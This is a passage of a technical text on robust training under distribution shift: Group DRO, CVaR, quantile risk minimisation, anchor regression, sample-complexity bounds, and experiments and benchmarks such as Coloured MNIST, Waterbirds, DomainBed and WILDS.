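In Group DRO, every training example comes with a group, which the model does not see in deployment. The groups can be domains, or combinations of label and shortcut such as "waterbird on land". (In other applications they can be groups of people with different preferences, or the tasks of a learning agent.) The set 𝒬 contains every mixture of the groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the objective is to

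minimise over f the maximum of R_g(f) over the groups g.

One could train at each step on whichever group currently has the highest loss, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and changes the weights gradually:

1. Pick a group g at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply q_g by exp(η_q · ℓ).
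3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the model's parameters by −η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ, an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

The step sizes η_q and η_θ control how fast the weights and the model change. Suppose that two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.336 and 0.509, and η_q is 0.01. After 1,000 draws from each group, the second group's weight is exp(0.01 × 1,000 × 0.173) ≈ 5.6 times the first's, or about 0.85 of the total. In real training, the extra weight would lower the second group's loss, which would slow the change.

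Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the average of the parameters over T steps approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In their experiments, the algorithm took less than 5% longer to run than plain training.

### Two choices of groups on Coloured MNIST

Suppose first that the groups are the two training domains of Coloured MNIST. In the loss table from the second section, the worst training loss is 0.509 for the colour predictor and 0.562 for the shape predictor, so the colour predictor does better under Group DRO, as it does under ERM.

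The predictor with the lowest worst-case loss uses both colour and shape. It is the best predictor for the second domain, where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, and it gives colour odds of 4 to 1 and shape odds of 3 to 1. Its loss is 0.415 in that domain and 0.308 in the first. No predictor can have a loss below 0.415 in the second domain, so none can have a lower worst-case loss. When colour and shape disagree, this predictor favours colour at odds of 4 to 3, so its accuracy in the test domain is 10%. Its test loss of 1.17 is lower than the optimal pooled predictor's 1.38 only because it is less confident.

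Group DRO fails here because the test domain is not a mixture of the training domains. V-REx extrapolates beyond such mixtures, and a model trained with it switches to using shape if the penalty is large enough.

A developer who knows that colour is the shortcut can instead define four groups, one for each combination of label and colour:

| Predictor | Worst loss, domains as groups | Worst loss, label and colour as groups |
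|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Colour | 0.509 | 1.897 |
| Both, optimal on pooled data | 0.423 | 1.518 |
| Both, optimal in the second domain | 0.415 | 1.277 |

Shape now has the lowest possible worst-group loss. In an equal mixture of the four groups, colour doesn't help predict the label, so no predictor can have an average loss below 0.562, and a predictor's largest group loss can't be lower than its average. The images and the algorithm are the same as before, but the mixtures of these four groups include domains where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. To get this protection, the developer must identify the shortcut in advance and record its value for every training example.

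### When nobody knows the groups

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) requires no groups. At level α, it is the average loss on the share α of examples that the model predicts worst. One can compute it as

CVaR(f) = minimum over t of { t + (1/α) · E[max(0, ℓ − t)] }.

The best t is the loss that a share α of the examples exceed, so only those examples contribute to the expectation. When α = 1, CVaR is the average loss, and as α shrinks, CVaR approaches the largest loss on any example.

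If a group makes up at least a share α of the data, its average loss can't exceed the CVaR, even if nobody knows the group exists. But protecting a small group requires a small α. In the Waterbirds training set, 56 of 4,795 photographs show waterbirds on land, so α would have to be at most about 1.2%. The objective would then depend on the 56 photographs with the highest losses, some of which may be mislabelled.

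Coloured MNIST shows how much damage noisy labels can do when a model is trained to minimise the CVaR. Shape and colour disagree on 32.5% of the pooled images, made up of 21.25% where colour is right and 11.25% where shape is right. When α = 0.2, the set 𝒬 contains a subpopulation made up only of images on which the two features disagree, with each feature right half the time. Nothing in these images helps to predict the label, so every predictor has an average loss of at least 0.693 on them. A model that always assigns probability 0.5 has exactly this loss on every image, so it minimises the CVaR. CVaR is a better choice when labels are clean, because a high loss is then more likely to indicate a neglected group.

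### Why weights may change nothing

If the groups are known, a simpler alternative to Group DRO is to give the examples in each group a fixed weight in the average loss, such as the inverse of the group's share of the data. Each photograph of a waterbird on land would then have a weight of about 86.

This may have no effect on a network that can fit all its training data. If an example has a large margin m, its cross-entropy is about e^(−m), and with weight w it is

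w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 86 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by log 86 ≈ 4.5. Gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps increasing the margins once the network classifies every example correctly, and a fixed difference of 4.5 matters less as the margins grow. For linear models, as explained in the second section, the weights have no effect in the limit.

Group DRO may not improve on ERM when a model can fit all of its training data. A model with a loss close to zero on every training example also has a loss close to zero in every group, so it is nearly optimal for both objectives. Sagawa and colleagues trained image and text networks until they fitted almost every training example in every group, but the networks still performed badly on new examples from some groups. These errors came from the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training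 examples and on new ones, which can be much larger for small groups.

Regularisation helps Group DRO by preventing a perfect fit to the training data. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on the squared weights of their image networks from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 or 1. A network trained with such a penalty can't fit every example. Under ERM, the errors tend to fall on the smallest group, because getting all 56 waterbirds on land wrong lowers average training accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Group DRO prevents this because that group would then have the largest loss, which is the loss it minimises. The penalty also narrows the generalisation gap, so a good result on the worst training group is more likely to carry over to new examples. On the hair-colour task in CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% for both objectives with the usual penalty. With the stronger penalty, it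 was 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for ERM.

Early stopping works similarly, by ending training before the network has memorised the small groups. It helped on the text task, where a stronger penalty did not. However, the objective can influence which of many perfect fits training reaches, since Group DRO beat ERM on Waterbirds by about 17 points in worst-group accuracy even with the usual penalty and near-perfect training accuracy.

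Even under the stronger penalty, Group DRO's training accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded its test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and only 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried minimising the maximum of

R_g(f) + C/√n_g,

where R_g is the training loss in group g, n_g is the number of examples in it and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, the extra term is 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.04 for a group of 3,000, so training has to push the loss of the small group lower. The same term would do nothing in ERM, where it would only add a constant to the average.

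Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some fixed weighting of the groups, combined with regularisation, can replace Group DRO. On Coloured MNIST with the domains as groups, for example, this weighting puts all the weight on the second domain. But finding the right weights generally requires solving the DRO problem first, and for non-convex losses they may not exist. In a counterexample with two data points, the DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a worst loss of 1.0.

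### Low risk in most domains

Minimising the largest loss can sacrifice performance in many domains for the sake of one unusual domain. Quantile risk minimisation instead asks for low risk in a stated share of domains. It assumes that training and future domains are random draws from one distribution over domains. For a chosen probability p, the aim is to

minimise t over f and t, subject to P(Rₑ(f) ≤ t) ≥ p,

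where the probability is over the draw of a domain e. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls this aim probable domain generalisation.

Suppose that in new domains colour agrees with the label between 70% and 100% of the time, with all values in that range equally likely. The colour predictor with a confidence of 0.85 then has an average and median (p = 0.5) loss of 0.423, a loss of 0.631 at p = 0.9, and a maximum loss of 0.683. The shape predictor's loss is 0.562 in every domain. Between these two predictors, quantile risk minimisation selects colour for p below about 0.77 and shape for p above it. Raising p therefore shifts the objective from performance in a typical domain towards performance in the worst one. Even at p = 0.9, the objective does not depend on how large the losses are in the worst 10% of domains.

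In practice, developers have few domains from which to estimate a quantile. With five training domains and no further assumptions, the quantile for any p above 0.8 is the largest of the five risks, so the objective is the same as Group DRO. To estimate risks larger than these, developers have to fit a smooth distribution to the five risks. If the distribution is normal, the quantile is the mean risk plus z times the standard deviation, where z is 1.64 for p = 0.95.

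For the colour predictor on the two training domains of Coloured MNIST, that gives 0.423 + 1.64 × 0.087 ≈ 0.565, just above the 0.562 of the shape predictor. Unlike Group DRO, this estimate favours shape over colour. But the estimate for the pooled predictor, which uses both features, stays below 0.562 until p reaches about 0.999, and two domains are too few to estimate such an extreme quantile reliably.

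### Robustness up to a chosen size of shift

Anchor regression, a method for predicting numbers, limits the size of the shift instead of the share of domains. Its anchors are outside variables that shift the data, such as the identity of the domain. For each example, let r be the prediction error and r̄ₑ the average error in its domain. With domains as anchors, the objective is to

minimise E[(r − r̄ₑ)²] + γ · E[r̄ₑ²].

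The first term measures errors within domains, and the second measures how far each domain's average error is from zero. With γ = 1 the sum is the ordinary mean squared error. A very large γ forces the average error to zero in every domain.

A variant of the example X₁ → Y → X₂ shows what intermediate values do. Let Y be X₁ plus noise, and let X₂ be Y plus noise plus an offset, which is +1 in one training domain and −1 in the other. If X₁ and both noise terms have mean zero and variance 1, the best predictor is (1 − b)·X₁ + b·X₂, with b = 1/(2 + γ). Its mean squared error in a new domain depends on the offset there:

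| γ | Weight b on X₂ | Error, offset 0 | Error, offset 1 | Error, offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Towards infinity | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For each finite γ, the predictor minimises the worst-case error over offsets of size up to √γ. With γ = 9, it protects against offsets up to three times as large as those in the training data. As γ grows, the predictor approaches the causal one, which uses only X₁ and is unaffected by offsets of any size in X₂. The causal predictor's error of 1.00 is twice the lowest error in the table, so a moderate γ is a better choice for a developer who expects only moderate offsets.

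This guarantee covers only additive shifts in linear models, in the directions seen during training. Coloured MNIST instead reverses the relation between colour and label in the test domain. If we code labels and colours as +1 and −1, both average zero in every domain, so a predictor that multiplies the colour by a constant also has an average error of zero in each one. Its anchor penalty is therefore zero for any γ.

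### How many domains a guarantee needs

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study how many training domains a developer needs for a classifier that minimises the worst error rate across them to work in new domains. They assume that training and future domains are drawn at random from the same distribution, and that at least one available classifier has a reasonably low error rate in all of them. They make no further assumption about how the domains are related.

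They give a small example in which ERM fails under these assumptions. One classifier has an error rate of 30% in every domain, while another has 0% in half the domains and 50% in the other half. ERM picks the second because its average error rate is lower, at 25%, although it is no better than guessing in half the domains (if there are two equally common labels). Minimising the worst error rate picks the first if the training data include both kinds of domain.

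The number of domains needed depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. Suppose an error rate above 30% counts as failure and one below 25% as success. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two parts, some available classifier succeeds in every domain of one part and fails in every domain of the other. The dimension d is the size of the largest shattered set. It is small if the domains resemble each other or if the classifiers succeed in mostly the same domains.

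Their main theorem says that if some classifier has an error rate sufficiently far below 25% everywhere, and the developer has estimated the error rates in n training domains accurately, then with probability at least 1 − δ the selected classifier fails in at most a share

constant × (d · log²n + log(1/δ)) / n

of new domains. They also prove a lower bound of a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, after adding a few domains to the family. No algorithm can therefore do much better in general.

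With five training domains, d = 1 and 95% confidence, the fraction in the upper bound is (2.6 + 3.0)/5 ≈ 1.1. Unless the unstated constant is well below 1, the theorem does not rule out the classifier failing in every new domain. If the constant were 1, the developer would need about 385 domains to lower the bound to 10%.

A simpler calculation doesn't depend on an unknown constant. Suppose a developer fixes a classifier before looking at any of the five domains, and it succeeds in all five. A classifier that fails in 45% of all domains would still do this with probability 0.55⁵ ≈ 5%, so the result can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a 45% failure rate in new domains. Reducing that figure to 10% takes 29 domains, with success in all of them. Training on the same five domains weakens the evidence, because the developer has selected the classifier for doing well there. Training hospitals are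 also rarely a random sample of the hospitals that will use the model.

### How many examples a guarantee needs

The 2025 theorem assumes that the error rate in each training domain is known accurately. Two preprints from September 2026 address how many examples this requires, but both have errors in their proofs.

Zheng (2026), *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, gives a formula in which the number of examples needed per domain falls towards a fixed minimum as developers add domains. With the paper's illustrative constants and a target excess loss of 0.1, the formula gives about 234 examples per domain for five domains and a minimum of 50. The derivation wrongly assumes that a single classifier fitted to all the domains has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each domain, when its loss is actually at least as high. For example,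 if two domains have the same inputs and opposite labels, any one classifier used for both has an average error rate of 50%, but the theorem implies that the excess loss goes to zero as the number of examples grows.

The other preprint, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), concludes that stronger regularisation gives tighter guarantees when data are scarce. This may well be true, but the paper's central bound is too strong. If a fixed classifier that is right half the time is tested on five domains with 100 independent examples each, replacing one domain can change the measured error rate by at most 0.2. The theorem then implies that the measured rate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true rate by more than 1.1 percentage points. Ordinary sampling noise makes the actual chance about 31%. Neither preprint gives a developer with five domains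 a number to rely on.

*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, October 2026) drops the assumption that domains are random draws. Its motivating example is diagnostic tools that a few large hospitals develop and small rural clinics then use. A classifier survives only if its error rate is at most a chosen level b in every training domain. In any new domain, the learned classifier is guaranteed to do about as well as the worst surviving classifier. This guarantee assumes only that some available classifier has an error rate of at most a, which is lower than b, in every training domain.

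The training domains limit how informative this guarantee is. On Coloured MNIST with b = 30%, a classifier that uses shape has an error rate of 25% in both training domains, and one that uses colour has error rates of 10% and 20%, so both survive. The colour classifier is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain, so the guarantee allows an error rate of about 90%.

Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of labelled examples needed for the guarantee with k training domains is

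b/(b − a)² · k · (v + log(1/δ)),

where v is the VC dimension of the available classifiers, the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. The factor k arises because, in the hardest cases, each domain exposes a different batch of bad classifiers, so the developer needs enough examples from every one. With five domains, a = 0.1, b = 0.2, v = 100 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10,300 examples in total, if we ignore constants and logarithms.

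The requirement shrinks if surviving classifiers may exceed b in a few domains. Allowing one failure in five domains replaces the factor 5 with 2, which gives about 4,100 examples. If the permitted share of failures is fixed, the total no longer grows with the number of domains. But the guarantee is weaker, because more classifiers survive and the worst of them may be worse.

These numbers are for simple classifiers. If a neural network could fit every labelling of its N training examples, its VC dimension would be at least N, and with these values of a and b the formula would require far more than N examples. The developer therefore can't use the formula to certify such a network, however much data they collect.

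Dwork and colleagues also asked whether a few labelled examples from the new domain would reduce the amount of training data needed. In the worst case, they help only once there are enough of them to train a classifier from the new domain alone. With v = 100 and a permitted excess error of 10 percentage points, that takes about 10,300 labelled examples from the new clinic, again ignoring constants. Real domains may be much easier than this worst case, but to show that they are, a developer would need to know something about how they are related.

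## Experiments with deliberately planted shortcuts

In a planted-shortcut experiment, researchers add a feature that predicts the label in the training data, such as a colour or a background, and reverse or rebalance its relation to the label in the test data. They choose how the training and test domains differ, whereas developers seldom know how their training domains relate to the places where a model will be used. A model that ignores the feature should be about as accurate in testing as in training, so a drop in accuracy measures how much the model relies on it.

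This design also allows controls that are rarely possible with natural data. Researchers can remove the shortcut to measure how well a model predicts from the stable feature alone. If they simulate all the data, they can compare the learned weights with the true ones. Arjovsky and colleagues did this in eight variants of a linear task based on the graph X₁ → Y → X₂, with ten causes and ten effects of the target. Some variants had hidden variables that influenced all the others, and some scrambled the inputs so that no single input was a cause or an effect. IRM's weights were the most accurate in all eight variants, and in most they were orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM's. ICP rejected most of the variables, so it put little weight on the effects but also missed many causes.

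### Coloured MNIST

In Coloured MNIST, the shape of the digit indicates the right label 75% of the time in every domain, while colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test domain. Arjovsky and colleagues trained each model ten times and obtained these average accuracies:

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
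| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM's accuracy fell 70 points from training to testing, while IRM's fell 4. IRM also closed about 89% of the gap in test accuracy between ERM and the model that never saw colour. To check for invariance more directly, Arjovsky and colleagues plotted, for each domain, how often the label was positive at each value of the model's score. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but still diverged at extreme scores, possibly because few examples had them.

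So IRM can find the stable feature when its assumptions hold, which here means there is one shortcut whose strength visibly differs between the training domains. But IRM works only with a suitable penalty weight λ, and the experiment does not show whether a developer could find such a weight without seeing the test domain.

### Tuning without the test domain

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the experiment in DomainBed, their software for comparing methods under equal conditions. For each method they drew 20 random combinations of settings, trained a network with each, and picked one of the 20 by its accuracy on validation images. They repeated the whole procedure three times. The table shows accuracy in the domain with reversed colours, depending on where the validation images came from:

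| Objective | Training domains | Each training domain left out in turn | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| IRM | 10.1% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| Group DRO, domains as groups | 10.0% | 10.2% | 37.4% |
| CORAL | 10.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MMD | 10.5% | 22.8% | 50.2% |

IRM's advantage over ERM is 35 points when the validation images come from the test domain and practically zero when they come from the training domains. The reason is simple. On new images from the training domains, a model that follows colour is right 85% of the time and one that follows shape 75% of the time. Anyone who selects by accuracy will therefore discard the better model, even if it is among the 20. Leaving out one training domain doesn't help either, because colour is still right 80% or 90% of the time in the domain left out. (The averages of 18.1% and 22.8% in the middle column varied widely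 between repetitions.)

In the last column, the MMD result is no better than random guessing, which would score 50% in the test domain. ERM gained 20 points from a better choice of settings, with no change to its objective.

DomainBed also used each of the other two domains as the test domain, and these results are a useful control. When the test domain is the one where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, the training domains are those with 90% and 10% agreement. Colour is then right half the time on the pooled training data, so it is useless as a predictor. ERM and IRM both reached 73.2% in this case, about the same as the model that saw only grey images in the experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. ERM learned the stable feature because the two training domains happened to cancel out the shortcut. DomainBed's 52.0% average for ERM on Coloured MNIST combines two results near the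 ceiling with one of 10.0%.

### Photographs and comments with known groups

Coloured MNIST has noisy labels, tiny images and a shortcut that predicts the label better than the stable feature does. Three other datasets are closer to ordinary tasks. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds from another collection, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The shortcut in CelebA's hair-colour task is gender, which nobody planted but which arises because blond men are rare among the photographs. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions certain demographic identities. With two labels and eight identity categories, it has 16 groups.

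Because annotators have recorded the shortcut for each example, researchers can compute accuracy separately in each group. They usually report the lowest of these figures, the worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy says little here, since the groups in which the shortcut fails are small:

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Examples left if all groups shrink to that size |
|---|---|---|---|
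| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 224 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 5,548 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with ERM and Group DRO under three kinds of regularisation, with these worst-group test accuracies:

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
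| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Within a row, the gain from Group DRO is as large as 79 points. This overstates its advantage, because the settings that help Group DRO hurt ERM. If we compare each method's best row, the gain is still large, at 26 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. Group DRO lowered average accuracy only slightly. With early stopping on Waterbirds, it averaged 93.2% and ERM averaged 93.8%. A developer who looked only at those averages would have chosen ERM, which misclassified 93% of its worst group.

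### What each method needs to know

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, which in CelebA means more than 160,000 photographs. Other methods ask for less:

| Method | How it treats the shortcut | Group labels needed to fit the model |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Does nothing about it | None |
| Spectral decoupling | Penalises large scores | None |
| Just Train Twice | Gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong | None |
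| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high loss | All training examples |
| Data balancing | Drops or reweights examples until the groups are equal | All training examples |
| Last-layer retraining | Refits only the network's final layer on balanced data | The examples used for refitting |

Data balancing is the most direct of these, because it breaks the association between shortcut and label before training starts. The DomainBed result with 90% and 10% agreement shows how well this can work when no examples have to be dropped. In Waterbirds, dropping examples until the groups are equal would leave 224 photographs, less than 5% of the training set. Reweighting keeps all the photographs, but it may have no effect on a network that can fit them all, for the reason given in the previous section. Dropping examples does lead to a different and possibly better solution, as Puli and colleagues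 point out, but it makes overfitting more likely.

Just Train Twice guesses the groups instead of using group labels. It trains a first model with ERM, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first model relies on the shortcut, these are mostly examples where the shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land. A related method, Correct-n-Contrast, also starts with an ERM model, but trains the second model to give similar features to examples that have the same label but seem to come from different groups. Both methods need a first model whose mistakes come from relying on the shortcut, so a first model that has memorised its training set is useless. Puli and colleagues suggest that memorisation is why Correct-n-Contrast did worse on Waterbirds in their tests than its inventors had reported. The inventors had used an unusually strong weight penalty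 to get a first model that relied on the shortcut without memorising the training set.

### Group labels used for tuning

A method that needs no group labels for training may still need them to choose its settings. Coloured MNIST shows why. Suppose that the first model in Just Train Twice follows colour and is therefore wrong on the 15% of training images where colour misleads. If each of these images then counts u times, colour has odds of 5.67/u to 1 in the reweighted data, and shape keeps its odds of 3 to 1. The best second model follows:

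- colour, if u is below about 1.9;
- shape, if u is between about 1.9 and 17;
- the opposite of colour, if u is above 17.

The range of good values is wide, but choosing by accuracy on ordinary validation images from the training domains would give a value below that range, because following colour is more accurate than following shape in those domains. Group labels make the choice easy, because in the worst group following shape is right 75% of the time and following colour is never right.

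Puli and colleagues measured how much this matters on real images and text. They ran each method twice over. In one setting, they chose the learning rate, the weight penalty and the method's own constants by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels there. In the other, they used no group labels at all and chose by accuracy averaged over the classes. The table shows worst-group test accuracy with and without group labels for validation:

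| Method | Waterbirds, with | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with | CelebA, without | CivilComments, with | CivilComments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.3% | 69.9% | 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0% | 60.0% | 81.1% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% | 69.9% | 67.8% |

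These figures are averages over only two random seeds. On Waterbirds, that is enough to distinguish spectral decoupling from ERM. With group labels, their standard deviations are 1.4 and 2.4 points, so both runs of spectral decoupling must have beaten both runs of ERM. On CelebA, ERM's standard deviation is 9.4 points, so its two runs were at least 13 points apart, and small differences in that column are not meaningful.

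How much group labels help in validation depends heavily on the method and the dataset. On CivilComments, Just Train Twice beat ERM by about 10 points with group labels for validation and lost to it by about 7 without them, so its whole advantage there came from tuning with those labels. Without the labels, spectral decoupling kept most of its advantage on CivilComments and all of it on Waterbirds. Like spectral decoupling, the other three margin-control losses use no group labels in training and beat ERM on every dataset, with or without group labels for validation.

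ERM itself gained about 15 points on CelebA from group labels used only for tuning. Puli and colleagues saw its worst-group accuracy there vary by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight penalty alone. They also cite earlier work that found a well-tuned ERM about as good as Just Train Twice. If only the new method is tuned with group labels, a comparison can therefore attribute to its objective a gain that ERM would also have made. ERM's figures in the table are also not directly comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who tuned their networks differently. Across the two papers, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 6.7% to 70.8%.

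Ordinary validation accuracy works better on Waterbirds than on Coloured MNIST. Puli and colleagues point out that when the stable feature determines the label, as in Waterbirds, only a model that relies on it more than on the shortcut can reach the highest validation accuracy. In Coloured MNIST, the most accurate model relies on the shortcut. Even when the stable feature determines the label, validation accuracy is a weak signal if the groups in which the shortcut fails are small, because errors on those groups barely lower the average.

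In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked six AI research agents to improve ERM on DomainBed's version of Coloured MNIST. Each agent had up to 100 attempts. In each, it used the language model GPT-5.4 to propose changes to the code, ran the changed code and saw its validation score. The unmodified code scored 28.7% in the test domain. The best agent, a tree search called The AI Scientist v2, raised this by an average of 24.5 points over three rounds, to about 53%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. The weakest agent gained 6.7 points. Later language models may do better, but the best agent's average is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing and well below the 65.2% that IRM reached in DomainBed with test-domain tuning.

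The agents also seem to have had validation images similar to those in the test domain, which a developer would lack. One agent, AIRA, gained 16.5 points in the test domain of Coloured MNIST. Across nine tasks including this one, its validation and test gains differed by only 0.7 points on average, so its validation accuracy here must have risen by about 10 points or more. Validation images from the training domains would not allow such a rise. A network that scores 28.7% in the test domain because it sometimes follows shape would already be right on about 82% of them, and no rule based on shape and colour exceeds 85%. The result therefore doesn't show that automated search can find the stable feature without images like those in the test domain.

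### Had plain training already learned the stable feature?

ERM's 10% test accuracy on Coloured MNIST doesn't show whether the network never learned to recognise digits or recognises them perfectly but gives more weight to colour, as the optimal pooled predictor does.

The difference matters because the second problem is much easier to fix. The optimal pooled predictor adds 1.73 to the log-odds for colour and 1.10 for shape. If it were refitted on images where colour agrees with the label half the time, the colour weight would fall to zero and the shape weight would stay the same. Test accuracy would rise from 10% to 75% without any change to how the network processes images. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), applies this idea to real networks by freezing every layer except the last and refitting that one on a small dataset with groups of equal size. If this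 works, the stable feature must already have been available to the last layer.

Some results above fit the idea that ERM learns the stable feature but weighs it badly. The ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 17.1%, where a network that always followed colour would have scored 10%. If it used only colour and shape, it followed shape on about 11% of the images where the two disagreed, so it had learned something about digits. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues' best ERM model was trained with a high learning rate and a strong weight penalty, and stopped after 13 passes through the data. Its loss was about 0.4 both where the shortcut worked and where it failed, which corresponds to a probability of about 67% for the correct label. Puli and colleagues think such settings keep the margins from growing and so have a similar effect to their own losses. However, different settings may also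 lead a network to learn different features, so this result doesn't settle whether ERM's problem is how it weighs the stable feature.

The simplicity bias experiments in the second section suggest that ERM can also fail to learn the feature, since the networks of Shah and colleagues ignored all the complex features. If the earlier layers have discarded the information that distinguishes a duck from a sparrow, no choice of weights in the last layer can recover it.

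Retraining the last layer on balanced groups protects against a change in how common each group is, but not against a change within a group. For example, the waterbirds photographed on land might be mostly gulls in the training data and mostly ducks in deployment. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the make-up of the smallest groups, including the mix of species in Waterbirds. DFR's worst-group accuracy fell substantially on a version of Coloured MNIST shifted in this way, and most of the methods compared had notable drops on Waterbirds.

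The paper's own method extends Group DRO by also letting the distribution inside each group change, up to a limit the developer chooses. It kept a high worst-group accuracy on the shifted digits, so the task was still solvable. This result doesn't show whether DFR failed because the frozen features lacked something or because the last layer had fitted the peculiarities of a few examples. Either way, equal group sizes are not enough, because the examples used for refitting must also resemble the members of those groups that appear in deployment. A developer without data from the new domain can't check that they do.

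## Benchmark comparisons of the objectives with plain training

Researchers test whether the new objectives also help on ordinary data by comparing them with ERM on domains not designed around a shortcut, such as photographs and paintings of the same objects. Until 2020 these comparisons were hard to interpret because papers used different networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, the software behind the tuning results in the previous section, to compare methods under equal conditions. They found that no method clearly beat a carefully tuned ERM.

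### The DomainBed comparison

The first version of the study, from July 2020, compared nine methods on seven image datasets (the conference version followed in 2021). Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST, whose domains are digits turned by different angles, are synthetic. The other five use natural images:

- PACS has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object.
- VLCS combines photographs from four older collections.
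- Office-Home has everyday objects in four styles, from clip art to ordinary photographs.
- Terra Incognita has wildlife images from four of the camera sites that Beery and colleagues studied.
- DomainNet, the largest, has objects in six styles.

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain, trained on the others, measured accuracy in the hidden domain, and repeated this for every domain. They tuned every method as they had on Coloured MNIST, with 20 random trials per hidden domain and three repetitions, which meant training 45,900 networks in all. On natural images, every method started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and used the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

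The table shows average test accuracy for ERM and five of the objectives from earlier sections. The last two columns leave out Coloured MNIST.

| Method | All seven, selected on training domains | All seven, selected on test domain | Other six, selected on training domains | Other six, selected on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
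| Group DRO, domains as groups | 65.5% | 68.4% | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 68.2% | 68.9% | 69.8% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any model-selection method. With test-domain selection, IRM's average over all seven datasets was slightly higher than ERM's, but only because IRM scored 11.7 points higher on Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, its average was 1.8 points lower. MMD's lead also came from Coloured MNIST. CORAL was the only one of the five that stayed ahead of ERM without that dataset, by about 0.3 points.

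Some objectives did real harm. On DomainNet, with selection on the training domains, Group DRO scored 33.7% and IRM 35.7%, against 41.2% for ERM.

ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. This is weaker evidence, because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used a smaller network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that some competing methods might overtake ERM if they had the same advantages. Giving each method 20 random trials doesn't make conditions perfectly equal either, because the trials are less likely to include a good combination of settings when a method has more settings to tune.

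They also question their own datasets, because it is not obvious that a network trained on photographs should recognise cartoons, and someone who needed a cartoon classifier could label a few cartoons.

### Shifts taken from applications

WILDS, a benchmark from 2021, answers part of this objection by using shifts that arise in applications, for example between hospitals, camera sites or the authors of product reviews. In its Amazon dataset, the task is to predict a review's star rating from its text, and each reviewer is a domain. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has reviews by 1,334 others. The benchmark ranks methods by accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so about 90% of reviewers get at least that accuracy. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization*, quote these figures from its public leaderboard:

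| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.0% | 54.2% |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| CORAL | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 52.4% |
| LISA, the best on the leaderboard | 70.7% | 54.7% |

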